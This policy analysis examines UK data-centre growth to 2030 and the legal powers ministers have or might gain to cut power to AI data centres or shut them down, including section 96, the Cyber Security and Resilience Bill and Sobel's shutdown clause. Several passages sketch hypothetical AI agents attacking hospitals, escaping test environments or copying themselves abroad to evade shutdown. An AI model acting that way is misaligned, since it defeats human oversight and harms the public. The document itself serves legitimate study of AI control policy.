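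Loughton needed only a tenth of the capacity a growth zone is supposed to support, and unlike most data centre projects in the queue, it already had a customer. Priority for grid capacity, which zones get and Loughton didn't, might have helped. Even so, Loughton's experience is a good reason to be sceptical when a developer promises 500 MW by 2030.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025. The plan was for 8,000 chips, which might have grown to 31,000. At Nscale's usual 2.2 kW of site capacity per chip, the larger number would need about 70 MW, which is still small beside OpenAI's American sites. OpenAI reportedly put the project on hold in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation, and it's unclear whether work has resumed.

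### 73 GW in the queue

The zones account for a small part of the capacity developers have requested. In July 2026, Ofgem counted about 315 data centre projects with connection contracts, totalling around 73 GW. Projects of 100 MW or more made up 93% of that capacity. The 40 largest totalled 31.4 GW, an average of 785 MW each.

The total has since grown to 373 projects and 75.8 GW, of which 8.2 GW had connection dates by 2030, according to Ofgem's December analysis (Campbell, 2026, *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*).

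Developers can't build anything like 73 GW soon. Ofgem estimates building that much would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's GDP in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

The queue is so long because a place in it costs little and is valuable. Land with planning permission and a grid connection sells for much more than land without them, so property firms apply for several sites and may need to sell only one to make a profit. Battery developers have responded to the same incentive, changing at least 9 GW of planned battery projects into data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

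In NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), a survey of projects seeking transmission connections, only 32% of the data centre projects had a customer. The developers of many others were waiting for a firm connection date before signing one. If 32% of the 73 GW went ahead, that would still be about 23 GW, so having a customer doesn't mean a project will be running by 2030.

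Ofgem wants to make speculation more expensive by charging data centres above 40 MW a proposed commitment fee of roughly £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. A 500 MW project would have to provide financial security of between £119 million and £356 million. The developer would get this back when the site connected and lose it if the project collapsed. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, enough money and orders for major electrical equipment.

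These reforms should make the queue shorter and more realistic, but data centres still won't use their full capacity as soon as they connect. If the whole 8.2 GW connected at an even pace from 2027 to the end of 2030, and demand at each site grew steadily to reach full capacity after seven years, the average that the industry gave NESO, the new sites would be using only about 2.3 GW by the end of 2030.

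### What the government means by 6 GW

Official documents use the 6 GW figure for two different things. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) puts the country's needs at "6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030". Clark and colleagues describe the government's estimate as 6 GW of data centre capacity, with no mention of AI. The science department's 2025 compute roadmap used a third wording, "AI-capable" capacity, which could include data centres used mostly for other work.

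Non-AI data centres might need 1.5 GW in 2030, a little more than McKinsey projected for 2026. That would leave about 4.5 GW for AI if the 6 GW covers all data centres, or bring the total to around 7.5 GW if it covers AI alone.

In the ten-year forecast published with its 2025 scenarios, NESO predicted 5.2 GW of connected data centres of all kinds in 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. The government's figure is within that range if it covers every data centre. If it covers only AI, the total including other data centres would be well above the range. The government's figure is also an estimate of what the country needs, whereas NESO was predicting what companies would connect.

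NESO planned to publish a new forecast in summer 2026. It told MPs beforehand that the capacity figure might rise while the energy figure fell, because of new information about how heavily data centres use their connections. In November, a NESO source gave a range of about 4 to 6 GW by 2030 (Alexander, 2026, in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). This range is close to the older one, and it is unclear whether it reflects the new forecast.

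NESO expected 5.2 GW of data centre capacity to use just over 20 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 2.3 GW. If network operators cut off every data centre in the country in 2030, they would reduce demand by about that much on a typical day, three or four times as much as now.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government published the Covenant on 28 October 2026, alongside the Budget, as opposition to data centres grew. Clark and colleagues describe it as voluntary. The Covenant sets five tests, which the government encourages all data centres to meet. "Strategic" data centres must meet them to get extra help.

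Under the first four tests, data centres should pay any energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. Strategic sites should agree a plan for investing in the local area. New buildings should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. Operators should train apprentices and favour British suppliers.

The fifth test is security. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post about the covenant, data centres should give the NHS and other public services secure access to compute, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and share relevant information with the government. They should also take part in government exercises on prioritising essential services.

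Those exercises could be useful in an AI emergency. Officials and operators might work out in advance which servers in a building support a hospital, so they know which others they could turn off. The information sharing could also give officials the number of AI chips at a site and a diagram of its circuits, if the government counts these as relevant. But the test is about keeping services running during a crisis, with no mention of stopping a dangerous AI system.

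In return, strategic sites can get reserved or reallocated grid capacity, and the government will help transfer existing contracts with connection dates before 2030 to these sites. A Ministerial Control Centre, a group of ministers chaired by the Minister for AI, will oversee this and try to get data centres built faster.

The government hasn't yet defined "strategic", and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test. A Scottish countryside campaigner told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". She was worried about the climate, but her criticism also applies to emergencies, because a company that didn't want the government's help could ignore the tests.

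The Covenant also promises a "tightly controlled framework" for temporary on-site generation, limited to "exceptionally strategic" projects that can't get grid capacity in time by other means. A government spokesperson told Alexander that exceptions to clean power would be allowed "only in extremely limited circumstances".

It's less clear what happens to everyone else. The Covenant is a policy paper, so it can't by itself stop a company that has planning permission and an environmental permit from running gas engines. Alexander, citing the BBC, lists projects near Slough and Cardiff and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire that were considering on-site gas turbines.

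### Whether the government or NESO can reduce a site's power

The Covenant doesn't seem to let the government reduce or cut off a data centre's power. Strategic operators must report whether they take part in flexibility services, which pay customers to lower their demand when the grid needs it, but taking part is voluntary. Ofgem's proposed fee and milestones don't provide a way to do this either, because they apply to projects still waiting to connect.

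Non-firm connections do create a right of this kind. The customer gets power sooner in exchange for accepting that its supply may be cut back in certain grid conditions until the network company has built enough new lines. In NESO's survey, 81% of projects were open to a non-firm connection or another compromise, such as connecting in phases, if it brought their connection date forward. If many of them sign non-firm agreements, NESO could reduce demand at some of the country's largest AI sites without a direction from a minister.

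The right would be narrow, though. It would allow a site to be cut back because a transmission line is overloaded, but not because of a dangerous training run or an attack on a bank. It would also end once the network company finishes the new lines.

Non-firm connections could still help indirectly. They would require a tested way for NESO to instruct a site to reduce demand and for the site to comply, and a minister could use the same arrangement under section 96.

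The government could also grant strategic status only to sites whose connection agreements allow disconnection on a minister's order. It has not yet published the full criteria for strategic sites, so it still has time to add this condition.

### Two projections for 2030

The power source for new sites mostly determines how much AI a direction to network operators could affect in 2030. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP) lists three options for developers: the electricity grid, on-site generation supplied by the gas grid, or an energy park where another company provides the power.

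Both projections here start from NESO's forecast of 5.2 GW. About 2 GW of that exists already, including 0.2 GW of AI, which leaves 3.2 GW of growth. For simplicity, both projections treat all of the growth as AI, so AI capacity in 2030 is 3.4 GW. This is probably a little high, since banks and websites will need some of the new capacity.

In the first projection, 10% of the new capacity uses its own generators as its main source of power. In the second, half of it does. The share of AI capacity that depends on the grid is then:

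(existing AI + new AI that relies on the grid) ÷ all AI capacity

| | Most new sites rely on the grid | Half of new capacity generates its own power |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity in 2030 | 3.4 GW | 3.4 GW |
| AI relying on the grid | 3.1 GW | 1.8 GW |
| AI with its own main power source | 0.3 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Share that relies on the grid | 91% | 53% |

In the first projection, a direction to network operators could remove the main power source from nearly all British AI. Many sites could keep running on diesel for a day or two, but to shut them down the minister would then need to deal only with their generators and fuel deliveries.

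In the second projection, nearly half of the capacity would keep running almost as normal, and it would be concentrated in a few places. If the self-powered sites averaged 400 MW, there would be only four, and they would be among the most likely places in Britain for a very large training run. The national average of 53% would be of little use to a minister worried about one particular model, because the direction would either cut off the main supply to that model's site or not.

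The first projection is closer to current policy, since the government says it will allow gas only in rare cases. The second would need about twice as much generation as the seven gas connections that data centres have already secured could support. *Pipe dream* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) estimates that these connections could support the equivalent of 0.7 to 0.9 GW, though some may be only for backup.

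If all seven gas sites ran continuously to power AI and no others followed, about three quarters of AI capacity would rely on the grid. That seems a reasonable central guess, but it's sensitive to how fast the grid expands. If late grid connections held data centre capacity to 3.7 GW, the bottom of NESO's range, while the same seven sites went ahead, the share relying on the grid would drop to about 58%. Delays like the one at Loughton would therefore slow the growth of British AI and put a larger share of it beyond the reach of network operators.

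More gas sites could follow quickly. Ofgem's data suggested that the gas networks had about 117 active cases, from first enquiries to formal applications. Ofgem attributed the rise in cases mainly to data centres that wanted to start earlier.

According to the law firm Linklaters, the Irish regulator decided in December 2025 to require new data centres above roughly 10 MW to provide their own generation or storage. The rule is meant to protect the grid, but it also makes it harder to stop a site by cutting off its grid supply. A data centre outside Dublin began running on its own separate power system in March 2026, the first in Europe to do so, according to Linklaters.

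A site that starts on gas may later come within reach of network operators, because developers usually want a grid connection eventually. If the gas engines were kept as backup, official figures would show the site as an ordinary grid customer, but a direction to its network operator would do little more than switch it back to gas. The government hasn't published its detailed conditions for temporary generation, so it could still require developers to remove the engines once the site is connected to the grid.

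## Proposed powers aimed at data centres themselves

A direction to a network operator won't stop a data centre that runs on its own gas engines, and it may take a day or two to stop one with full diesel tanks. An order to the data centre's operator would avoid this problem, because that operator controls the generators and can turn off the servers.

In 2026, the UK Parliament debated two proposals to give ministers powers over data centres while considering the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would update Britain's main cyber security rules. The government wanted a power to direct data centre operators for reasons of national security. Alex Sobel wanted ministers to be able to have data centres shut down in an AI emergency. As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was not yet law.

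### Which data centres the Bill covers

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require organisations that run essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The Bill adds data centres to the list of essential services. It covers sites with a rated IT load (the power available to the computers, excluding power for cooling) of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own use.

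These thresholds would exclude very little frontier AI compute. At 1.9 kW per chip, 1 MW can power about 500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 10 MW about 5,000. An AI company could run copies of a finished model in its own 9 MW hall without being covered by the rules, but the hall would be far too small for one of the largest training runs.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed closing this gap. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have covered a data centre of any size if the regulator, Ofcom, thought an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

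Operators would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The duty would also cover serious breaches that hadn't yet disrupted anything, so officials might learn that an AI system had broken into a data centre's controls before it did any damage. But an attack by AI agents could be over well before the 24-hour deadline for the first notice.

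### National-security directions

Part 4 of the Bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to organisations that the Bill regulates. The Secretary of State would have to consider the direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate. The threat to national security would also have to involve the security of computer systems or networks, because that is the Bill's subject.

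Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a transcript of the June Commons debate, includes amendments that list four kinds of regulated body: operators of essential services, digital service providers such as cloud companies, managed service providers (which run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers. A data centre operator would be in the first group. An AI company that only rents data centre space might not be in any of them, and the minister would then have to direct its landlord instead.

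| | Section 96 | National-security direction under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not yet law |
| Trigger | A need to protect electricity installations, or an emergency that may disrupt supplies | A national security risk involving computer systems |
| Who must obey | Electricity licence holders and some exempt companies | Data centre operators, cloud companies and other regulated bodies |
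| Speed | A written direction after consultation | Similar, probably with exceptions to the duty to consult |
| Secrecy | The minister can withhold the direction from Parliament and ban disclosure | The minister can redact the direction and probably ban disclosure |
| Penalty | None specified, so the minister would need a court order | A fine of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
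| Appeal | Judicial review | Probably also judicial review |

The two powers would probably be about equally fast, since neither needs a vote in Parliament or a court order first. The Bill's consultation rules seem to follow a 2021 telecoms security law, under which ministers consult companies only as far as is reasonably practicable and can skip consultation if it would harm national security. Section 96 has no such exception for national security.

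A bigger difference is that a data centre company with worldwide sales of £500 million could be fined £50 million for disobeying a direction, while an electricity company that disobeyed a section 96 direction would face no penalty until it also defied a court. However, the data centre company would have more reason to resist, because the direction would shut down its own business.

MPs worried about how secret the directions could be. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the minister whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions that the government had redacted, and the minister gave a one-word answer, yes. Two weeks later, after members had received a letter, Spencer raised the exchange again as a point of order (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

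### Whether a direction could require a shutdown

The Bill doesn't seem to mention shutting down a data centre. Clause 43 lists types of requirement a direction can impose. When the government announced the Bill in 2025, it gave isolating high-risk systems as an example of what a minister might order.

Isolating a system could be almost as effective as turning it off. If an AI agent in a Slough data centre were breaking into hospital computers, the operator could disconnect the agent's servers from every network. This would stop the attack from those servers and prevent anyone from copying the model abroad over the internet. The operator could do this without touching the racks that hold a bank's records, and it would work however much diesel the site had for its backup generators.

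Section 96 is also weakest in this case, because an attack on hospitals may have no link to electricity. National security is a much easier test to meet. If isolating the servers wasn't enough, perhaps because the agent kept finding new connections, ordering the operator to turn the servers off would go only slightly further. A court would probably accept that as a proportionate way to protect other computer systems.

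The minister would have more trouble with a training run that was only feared to be dangerous. National security might well be at stake, but the run may not yet threaten any computer system. The company would point out that Parliament meant the Bill to keep data centres secure and running, and that ministers can't use a power for a purpose Parliament didn't intend. The company's argument would be weaker if the model had already tried to escape from its test environment, since the data centre's own systems would then be under attack from inside.

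The minister could probably use a direction to have particular servers turned off during an attack, but probably not to ban a company from training a model because of what the model might become. An order to close a whole data centre would be harder to defend than the first and easier than the second. It would be easiest to defend if the AI system had spread through the building and nobody could tell which servers were safe.

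A direction would also depend on the operator's co-operation. If the operator refused or had lost control of the building, the threat of a fine wouldn't shut the data centre down. The minister might then use section 96 to have the network operator cut the supply, if there was a real link to electricity.

### Sobel's shutdown clause

Sobel proposed his clause with help from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. By early June, 11 other MPs had signed it. Seven were Labour and two were Conservatives, including the former science minister George Freeman. The others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

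Sobel's clause sets a three-part test for an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system or network;
- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it; and
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of leading to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's defence or security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. An attack on hospitals or banks could easily qualify. In such an emergency, the minister could order an AI system or a whole data centre to be shut down.

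However, ministers would have had to make regulations before they could use this power, because the clause provided only that regulations "may" confer it. A government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made the regulations, though it would still have had to publish reports on AI emergencies every six months.

The clause is also poorly suited to the danger that most worries ControlAI. It defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that run essential services. A model still in training, or used only for a company's own research, isn't available to either group. The clause also requires an actual compromise, not just a well-founded fear of one. If a company in Britain were a week away from finishing a superintelligent system and nothing had gone wrong yet, the clause wouldn't let the minister stop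 it.

The clause mentions superintelligence only in the list of dangers that the six-monthly reports would have had to consider. ControlAI says the clause's definition of superintelligence could have been the first in law. The definition would not have affected when the minister could order a shutdown.

The definition causes a similar problem if criminals steal a model and run it privately in a British data centre. Few people in the UK would have access to their copy. The minister would have to argue that the AI system in question was the original model, which millions of people use, and a judge might not agree. Under section 96, it doesn't matter who has access to the AI system if it may disrupt electricity supplies.

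The clause was more useful on preparation. Regulations under it would have had to make operators:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- keep secure lines of communication with the minister;
- take part in regular emergency exercises; and
- report on the incident and reduce the risk of another before restarting.

Section 96 requires none of this. A minister who used it today would rely on network operator and data centre staff who had probably never practised such a shutdown.

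Breaking these rules on preparation would have been a crime. The clause didn't expressly make it a crime to disobey a shutdown order, although the regulations could probably have done so by adding compliance with such orders to the list of requirements. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or was about to, the regulations could have let officials themselves close the premises and turn off the systems.

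The clause also had stronger safeguards than section 96. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had to report the order and the reasons for it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause made no exception for national security. If officials had intervened to enforce the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel or change what they had required, or to award compensation. A company that loses its electricity supply under section 96 has no statutory right to compensation.

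### The Commons debate in June

MPs debated the clause and more than a dozen others on 16 June. They mostly discussed ordinary cyberattacks, including the 2025 attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. Several wanted the Bill to cover retailers, food companies or local councils. Others worried about equipment from China and the government's dependence on American cloud companies.

Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them.

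Another, more modest amendment in the debate would have required the government's cyber incident team to share technical information with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours if machine learning had played a material part in an incident. This would have helped the officials who might have to advise on stopping the next attack, although it wouldn't itself have stopped an attack.

MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected a plan for a national strategy on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, and also voted on a proposal for a register of hostile foreign powers. It's unclear whether they voted separately on the shutdown clause. The clause didn't become part of the Bill, which went to the House of Lords the next day.

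### The Lords and the government's rejection

At the Bill's second reading in the Lords, the government described data centres as "a key part of the modern world" and stressed that operators would have to secure their networks (Westminster Brief). The government wanted the Bill to help keep data centres running, so adding a power to turn them off was bound to be difficult.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, nevertheless took up the idea with his own amendment. Peers began examining the Bill in Grand Committee on 1 September. They can't hold votes there, and any member can block an amendment by objecting, so the government didn't need a majority to keep a shutdown power out of the Bill at that stage.

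The press soon reported the peers' call for a "kill switch". ITPro reported on 7 September that critics welcomed the aim but also wanted British companies to depend less on foreign technology. One reason had come up in the June debate, when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded MPs that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A British shutdown power couldn't turn off that model's servers in America.

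The government rejected the idea on 11 September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone else developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report.

### The government's own AI clause

A month later, on 12 October, the government was more willing to put AI in the Bill. It said it would explore ways for the Bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human oversight (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It also wanted to find ways for companies to report near misses. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government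 thought these incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than other emergencies.

The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026) gives a more dramatic account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece for the magazine UnHerd. She reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clause that leaves the details to regulations can allow much more than a government currently plans to do.

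Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown. But if the clause covers foreign companies, it is consistent with the government's reason for rejecting the kill switch. A right to test a model in California before it causes harm might be more useful than a right to turn off its copies in Slough, if the company and the US government cooperated.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Business Quarter reports that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, so the two Houses hadn't yet agreed on the whole text. They must do so before the bill can receive royal assent and become law. It isn't clear which amendments MPs accepted, but the government's own AI clause probably survived because the government has a large majority in the Commons.

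### Is there really no power to shut down a data centre?

Supporters of the shutdown clause say Britain has no way to shut down a dangerous data centre. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable".

Ministers already have some power over data centres, so the claim that no power exists is wrong if taken literally. If an AI system in Britain attacked the grid, the minister could almost certainly use section 96 to have its data centre disconnected. If it attacked hospitals or banks instead, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. Both laws could apply even though neither mentions AI or data centres.

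The claim is much closer to the truth for a training run feared to be dangerous, because neither law fits that case well. Sobel's clause wouldn't have closed this gap, because it didn't cover models in training either. Supporters who worry mainly about superintelligence would be better served by a clause that applies before a company releases a model and doesn't depend on an attack.

The best argument for these powers is readiness. In an emergency, officials using section 96 would have to decide whether the legal test was met, find the right circuits and then deal with the generators while an attack was under way. A law written for the purpose could settle most of these questions in advance. The government could also do much of this without a new law, by running exercises with network operators and the largest data centres, but there is little public sign that it has.

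Ministers could have answered Sobel by pointing to their existing powers, but it's unclear whether any have done so in Parliament. After the June debate, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to MPs to answer their points. UK Parliament's summary of the letter lists the food sector, internet-connected devices and "protections in the legislation", but doesn't mention shutdowns or electricity. In October, Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal", without listing them.

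This silence may be because officials have not thought of section 96 as a power over AI, or because they doubt that it would survive a legal challenge. Ministers may also prefer not to tell investors in data centres that the government can already have the centres' power cut off.

### Does it matter if the same model runs abroad?

The government's argument is strong when the danger comes from a widely used model. Britain probably has about 0.3% of the world's AI compute, and companies train the largest models elsewhere. If ministers shut down every copy of such a model in Britain, the company could switch most of its users to copies in other countries within minutes. If an AI attack on British hospitals were equally likely to come from any AI chip in the world, the chance that it came from Britain would be about 1 in 300.

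The real chance is probably higher, because attackers often like to use servers in the country they are attacking, where their traffic looks less suspicious. But most attacks would still come from abroad, and a power to shut down British data centres would not affect those.

Supporters can reply that a power can be worth having even if it doesn't work every time. Some attacks will come from a British data centre, and turning off the servers could then save hours. A copy of the model in another country might continue the attack, but it could have to start again if the passwords and other access the agent had gained were stored only on the British machines. Some models may exist in only one place, such as a stolen model that criminals have modified or a new one that a company hasn't yet copied.

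Nearly every country could also use the argument from foreign copies to justify doing nothing, because most have only a small share of the world's AI compute. If a dangerous model were running in 20 countries, governments would have to act together to stop it, and each would need the legal power to shut down the data centres on its own territory. Britain could hardly ask the United States to turn off a model there while saying it had no power to do the same at home.

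The government has a better objection to the equipment Sobel's clause would have required. If every large data centre could be shut down remotely, a hostile state or an AI system might find a way to do it. The chair of Parliament's national security committee told MPs in the June debate that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses from China. A hidden switch in a data centre that serves the NHS would do considerably more harm.

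This is a reason to design the equipment carefully, but not necessarily to leave it out. The clause didn't require a remote switch. An operator could keep a secure phone line to the government and have trained staff turn off the servers and generators by hand. That would be slower than a switch in Whitehall, perhaps by 10 or 20 minutes, but much harder to hack.

The value of a shutdown power also depends on how much AI compute Britain ends up with. If AI capacity grows from about 0.2 GW to more than 3 GW by 2030, more attacks could start in Britain, and a company might train a frontier model there. The case for a power over data centre operators would be strongest if many of the new sites ran on gas.
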